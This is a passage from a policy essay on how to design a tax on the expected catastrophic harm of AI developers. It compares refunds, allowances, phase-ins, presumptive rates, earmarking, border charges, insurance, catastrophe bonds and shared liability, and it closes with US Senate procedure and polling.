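In Sweden, no owner has ever produced more than 12% of the energy, so every plant has faced at least 88% of the charge. A developer with 60% of the AI market would face only 40% of a similar charge. The government could raise the rate to compensate, but a rate high enough for that developer would be too high for a developer with 10% of the market.

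Refunds also discourage companies from helping each other. If B gave A a safety technique that removed one unit of A's harm, B's refund would fall by $50 million. If the two developers agreed to cut one unit each, their charges and refunds would fall by the same amount and neither would save anything, so they would do better to agree to make no cuts. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner warn about both problems, which would matter more in AI, where a few companies do much of the safety research.

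The refund also needs a common measure of output. Swedish power stations and paper mills all produce useful energy, but AI developers have no obvious common output. A refund per token would pay companies to generate more text, and a refund proportional to revenue would favour companies that already had customers.

Some releases that cause more harm than good would also go ahead. A release that earns $1.5 billion, needs $1 billion of safeguards and leaves $1 billion of expected harm would lose money under an ordinary tax. If the developer got its $1 billion of tax back, it would make $500 million, and society would still lose $500 million. This problem mattered little in Sweden, because Sterner and Höglund estimate that an ordinary tax at the same rate would have cut energy output by only 2–3%. With AI, stopping some releases may be the main purpose of the tax.

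A fixed allowance would keep more of the incentive. Sterner and Höglund describe a scheme by the economist Jack Pezzey in which companies pay for pollution above a set baseline and earn money for staying below it. If both developers had a baseline of 2 units, A would again pay $100 million and B would gain $100 million, but one more unit would cost either developer the full $100 million. B would also lose nothing by helping A.

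However, the government would have to pay both companies if both fell below their baselines. Companies would lobby for high baselines, as power companies did for free permits, and newcomers would want baselines too. A fixed allowance still looks better than a refund based on output for an industry with so few companies, as long as officials set it once and ignore later changes in a company's size or risk.

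### Phase-ins, thresholds and credits

A new tax is hardest on companies in its first years, when they are also paying for new safeguards. The government could start by charging 20% of the expected harm and add 20 percentage points each year until it reached 100%.

A phase-in gives companies a reason to rush releases before the rate rises. If a release adds $1 billion of expected harm and the rate rises by 20 percentage points in January, releasing it in December saves $200 million, which could tempt a developer to skip a month of testing. Raising the rate in equal monthly steps would reduce the saving to about $17 million. A phase-in also keeps the tax low for the next few years, which could be the most dangerous.

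Legislators should pass the whole schedule of tax increases at the start, because companies would then have to change the law to stop an increase. The schedule should also adjust the tax rates for inflation. Sweden kept its charge at 40 kronor from 1992 until 2008, and Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner calculate that it had lost 28% of its real value by 2007.

Thresholds reduce opposition by exempting most companies, but they give companies near the line a reason to stay under it. Sweden's charge at first covered only plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. When Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 in 1996, fifteen plants producing 50–55 gigawatt-hours entered the scheme. Sterner and Höglund suspect that some of them had stayed just under 50 to avoid the charge, but they accounted for only 1.7% of the scheme's output.

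An AI tax could exempt the first $50 million of each company's expected harm and charge only for the rest, so that no company would face a huge bill for slightly exceeding the limit. But a company with $500 million of expected harm could split into ten equal companies and owe nothing. Officials could prevent this by treating companies with the same owner as one. Ten separately owned companies with $50 million of expected harm each would still owe nothing, even though together they would be just as dangerous.

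Credits lower the tax for companies that prove they have good safeguards. The details of a credit matter because companies will do whatever earns it. In Faivre and Cen's copyright example, a credit for the total amount an AI company pays artists encourages a few large deals, while a credit for the number of artists it pays encourages many tiny payments. Similarly, a credit for safety spending would encourage a developer to relabel its ordinary engineers as safety staff.

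A better approach is to presume that a model is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise. Sterner and Höglund describe such "presumptive taxes", and Sweden's scheme includes a version in which a plant that doesn't meet the rules for measuring its emissions must use a calculated figure, which is higher than a measured one would be. Under a risk tax, a developer would pay a high standard rate if it refused outside testing and could pay less if it opened its records.

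This would make secrecy expensive. Small developers would object that they couldn't afford the tests, so the government might have to pay for theirs. Developers with dangerous models would object too, but they couldn't easily complain about the rate without explaining why they wouldn't take the tests.

### Promising the revenue to someone

The government could instead keep the revenue and earmark it by law for a particular purpose. Earmarking can create a group that will fight for the tax, as it did in California in 2016, when doctors' and hospitals' groups helped pay for the campaign for a higher cigarette tax.

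The revenue could fund oversight. Faivre and Cen point out that tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their federal regulator. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, up to $10 million, which is at most 1% of what a single developer would pay under a $1 billion risk tax. But regulators are few and usually can't campaign, so funding oversight would do more to improve the tax than to protect it from company opposition.

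Workers are a larger group. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs have introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Common Dreams says would tax the industry's largest companies to fund a federal jobs programme. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel report that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres to help the communities and workers those centres affect most. They complain that politicians are arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for.

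If revenue from a risk tax funded a jobs programme, legislators would be tempted to choose the rate that covered the programme's budget, much as Congress chose the Superfund rates to raise a target sum. The revenue would also fall as the tax made AI safer. Suppose the programme received $2 billion a year from the tax and better safeguards then halved the expected harm. The programme would lose $1 billion a year, and the people who depended on it would have a reason to deny that AI had become safer.

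A tax on automation has less of this problem. In a statement from Rep. Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth says that if companies are wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, the tax will raise little money. In that case, there would be less need for the jobs programme. A government could give a risk tax a similar balance by reserving a fixed sum for oversight and sending everyone an equal share of the rest. People would welcome these payments, but the payments wouldn't fund anyone's salary.

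Companies may defend a tax they pay if they get something they value in return. Norwegian companies can avoid the country's tax on nitrogen oxides by joining a fund, which charges them for their emissions and pays for projects that reduce them. In 2026 the government asked whether to abolish the tax. Norsk Industri, a federation of industrial employers, replied that the government should keep it until 2030, because without the tax the fund would close and companies would probably cancel planned projects (Norsk Industri, *Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften*, 2026).

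The federation also said there were good reasons to abolish the tax eventually, since it had largely achieved its purpose. It was defending the subsidies more than the tax. A similar fund for AI could pay for secure data centres or research on monitoring, but some of the money would go to safeguards that companies would have bought anyway.

### Charging foreign developers

Companies will say that a national tax sends AI development abroad. A border charge partly addresses this objection by making foreign developers pay the same rate to serve customers in the country. The government could deduct any risk tax that a developer had already paid at home, as the European Union does with carbon prices on some imports. Other governments would then have a reason to adopt the tax, because otherwise the money would go to the importing country.

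Foreign developers would resist the tax, and their governments might retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a digital services tax, which fell mainly on US technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The United States could impose a border charge on AI with less risk of retaliation than Canada could, since most frontier developers are American. A high standard rate for untested models would help officials tax foreign models they can't inspect.

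Ramzanali's options include a tariff on AI chips and a fee on exporting them. Chips are easier to count than risks are to measure, and an export fee could raise the cost of training models in countries with no risk tax. But the fee would charge careful and careless buyers the same amount, and Nvidia would lose sales. It might also be illegal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

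An agreement between countries would work better than a border charge, since it could also cover developers that sell nothing abroad. Only a few countries would have to join at first, because so few have frontier developers. But such agreements tend to weaken under pressure from powerful members. In 2021, for example, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt US companies from parts of it.

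### Letting someone else set the price

Companies that distrust officials' estimates of risk might accept a price set by an insurer, which would lose money if it got the price wrong. If the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, an insurer that charged too little could go bankrupt, and one that charged too much would lose customers to competitors.

Insurers aren't eager to do this. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers already refuse to sell OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover for ordinary lawsuits. Large companies could set up subsidiaries to insure themselves, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, but then no outsider would check the price. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could require them to have cover and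 push insurers to offer it through a joint company.

US nuclear power uses both arrangements. By the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. For an incident that costs $1 billion, those estimates imply annual premiums of $2.5 million and $50,000 per reactor. The insurers' success is encouraging, but Congress had capped the industry's liability in 1957, so they never had to price the worst accidents. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from more demand for such insurance.

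In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, which would spread the risk to investors. Investors put money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors eventually get it back. Developers that score better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less interest.

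The bond contract has to define what counts as a disaster. Investors could lose their money when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow, or when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission. The bond could also pay out once AI had caused a certain amount of damage across the whole industry, but then investors in a careful developer's bond might lose money because of another developer's accident.

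Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, for taking a risk that nobody understands well:

interest = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350–500 million of cover, at most 0.05% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Under a risk tax, a developer with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing such a catastrophe would owe $1 billion a year, a hundred times what it would pay for its bond. Companies might welcome the bonds because they would pay so much less.

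A legal minimum could make the bond market larger, and Reti and Weil think it could reach $3–5 billion within years. Developers would resist a high minimum and the outside audits that investors would need. Investors might also hesitate, because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too. Like insurance, the bonds can't price extinction.

Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) instead proposes that if one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to its risk. A formula would estimate each developer's risk from its computing power, model size and revenue.

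The developer worth $100 billion that might cause a $1 trillion loss couldn't pay for $900 million a year of its expected harm, so its rivals would cover that amount. A rival with a 40% share would expect to pay $360 million a year. If that rival shared a safety technique that halved the first developer's risk, it would save $180 million a year. Under Swedish-style refunds, sharing the technique would cost it money.

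A developer might become less careful if other companies had to pay for the harm it caused. Gil Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the company responsible has run out of money. That gives the company no more incentive to be careful than it had before, so the scheme relies on pressure from its rivals. They would have good reason to demand strict rules for the most reckless company, which would divide the industry's lobbyists.

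Rich and careful companies would probably resist the most, since they would be paying for other people's mistakes. The formula would make this worse because it mostly measures size. Gil Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from competition law, but companies could use their safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers. The scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable.

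### Getting the tax through Congress

A risk tax could pass the US Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most AI regulation would need 60 of the 100 votes. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to any part of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A risk tax would probably survive such an objection, but a requirement that every developer submit to safety tests might not, even if officials needed the results to calculate the tax. A high standard rate with a discount for tested models would be easier to defend, because the tests would be voluntary.

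The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 was part of a reconciliation bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, says Republicans had made the ban a budget measure by tying it to $500 million of federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Clinton's BTU tax was also part of a reconciliation bill, and a single Democratic senator on the tax committee blocked it. A party with 51 votes can lose very few of them, so companies need to persuade only a few senators.

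A president who disliked the tax could veto it, and a later majority could repeal it as easily as it was passed. Support from one or two frontier developers would make a veto or repeal less likely. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the AI taxes that members of Congress had proposed, and neither replied.

### What the public says

Americans generally support taxing AI companies, but how many do depends on the question. In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten supported making the companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Support was 64% among people who learned that Senator Sanders was behind the plan.

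Taxes look less popular when people can choose other policies too. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people ticked the policies they would ask for from a list. A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay for a dividend came first, but only 39.9% chose it, barely more than the 37.3% who chose free retraining. Some wanted to ban AI (17.7%) or do nothing (8.7%).

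Political groups published several of the other polls, and such groups have a reason to choose questions likely to produce the results they want. Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned one in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI. Ramzanali reports that Project 270 published the October poll that found majority support in battleground states.

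How the government would spend the money also affects support. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, found that 74% of voters would back a tax on AI companies to train displaced workers, but only 59% would back one to fund a universal basic income. Earmarking the revenue for a popular purpose could therefore matter as much as the choice of tax.

None of these questions described a tax that rises with the danger a company creates, so the answers show that voters are willing to charge AI companies, but not that they want such a tax. The respondents also had not yet seen a campaign against it. California's 2012 cigarette tax proposal started with a large lead and lost after tobacco companies campaigned against it.
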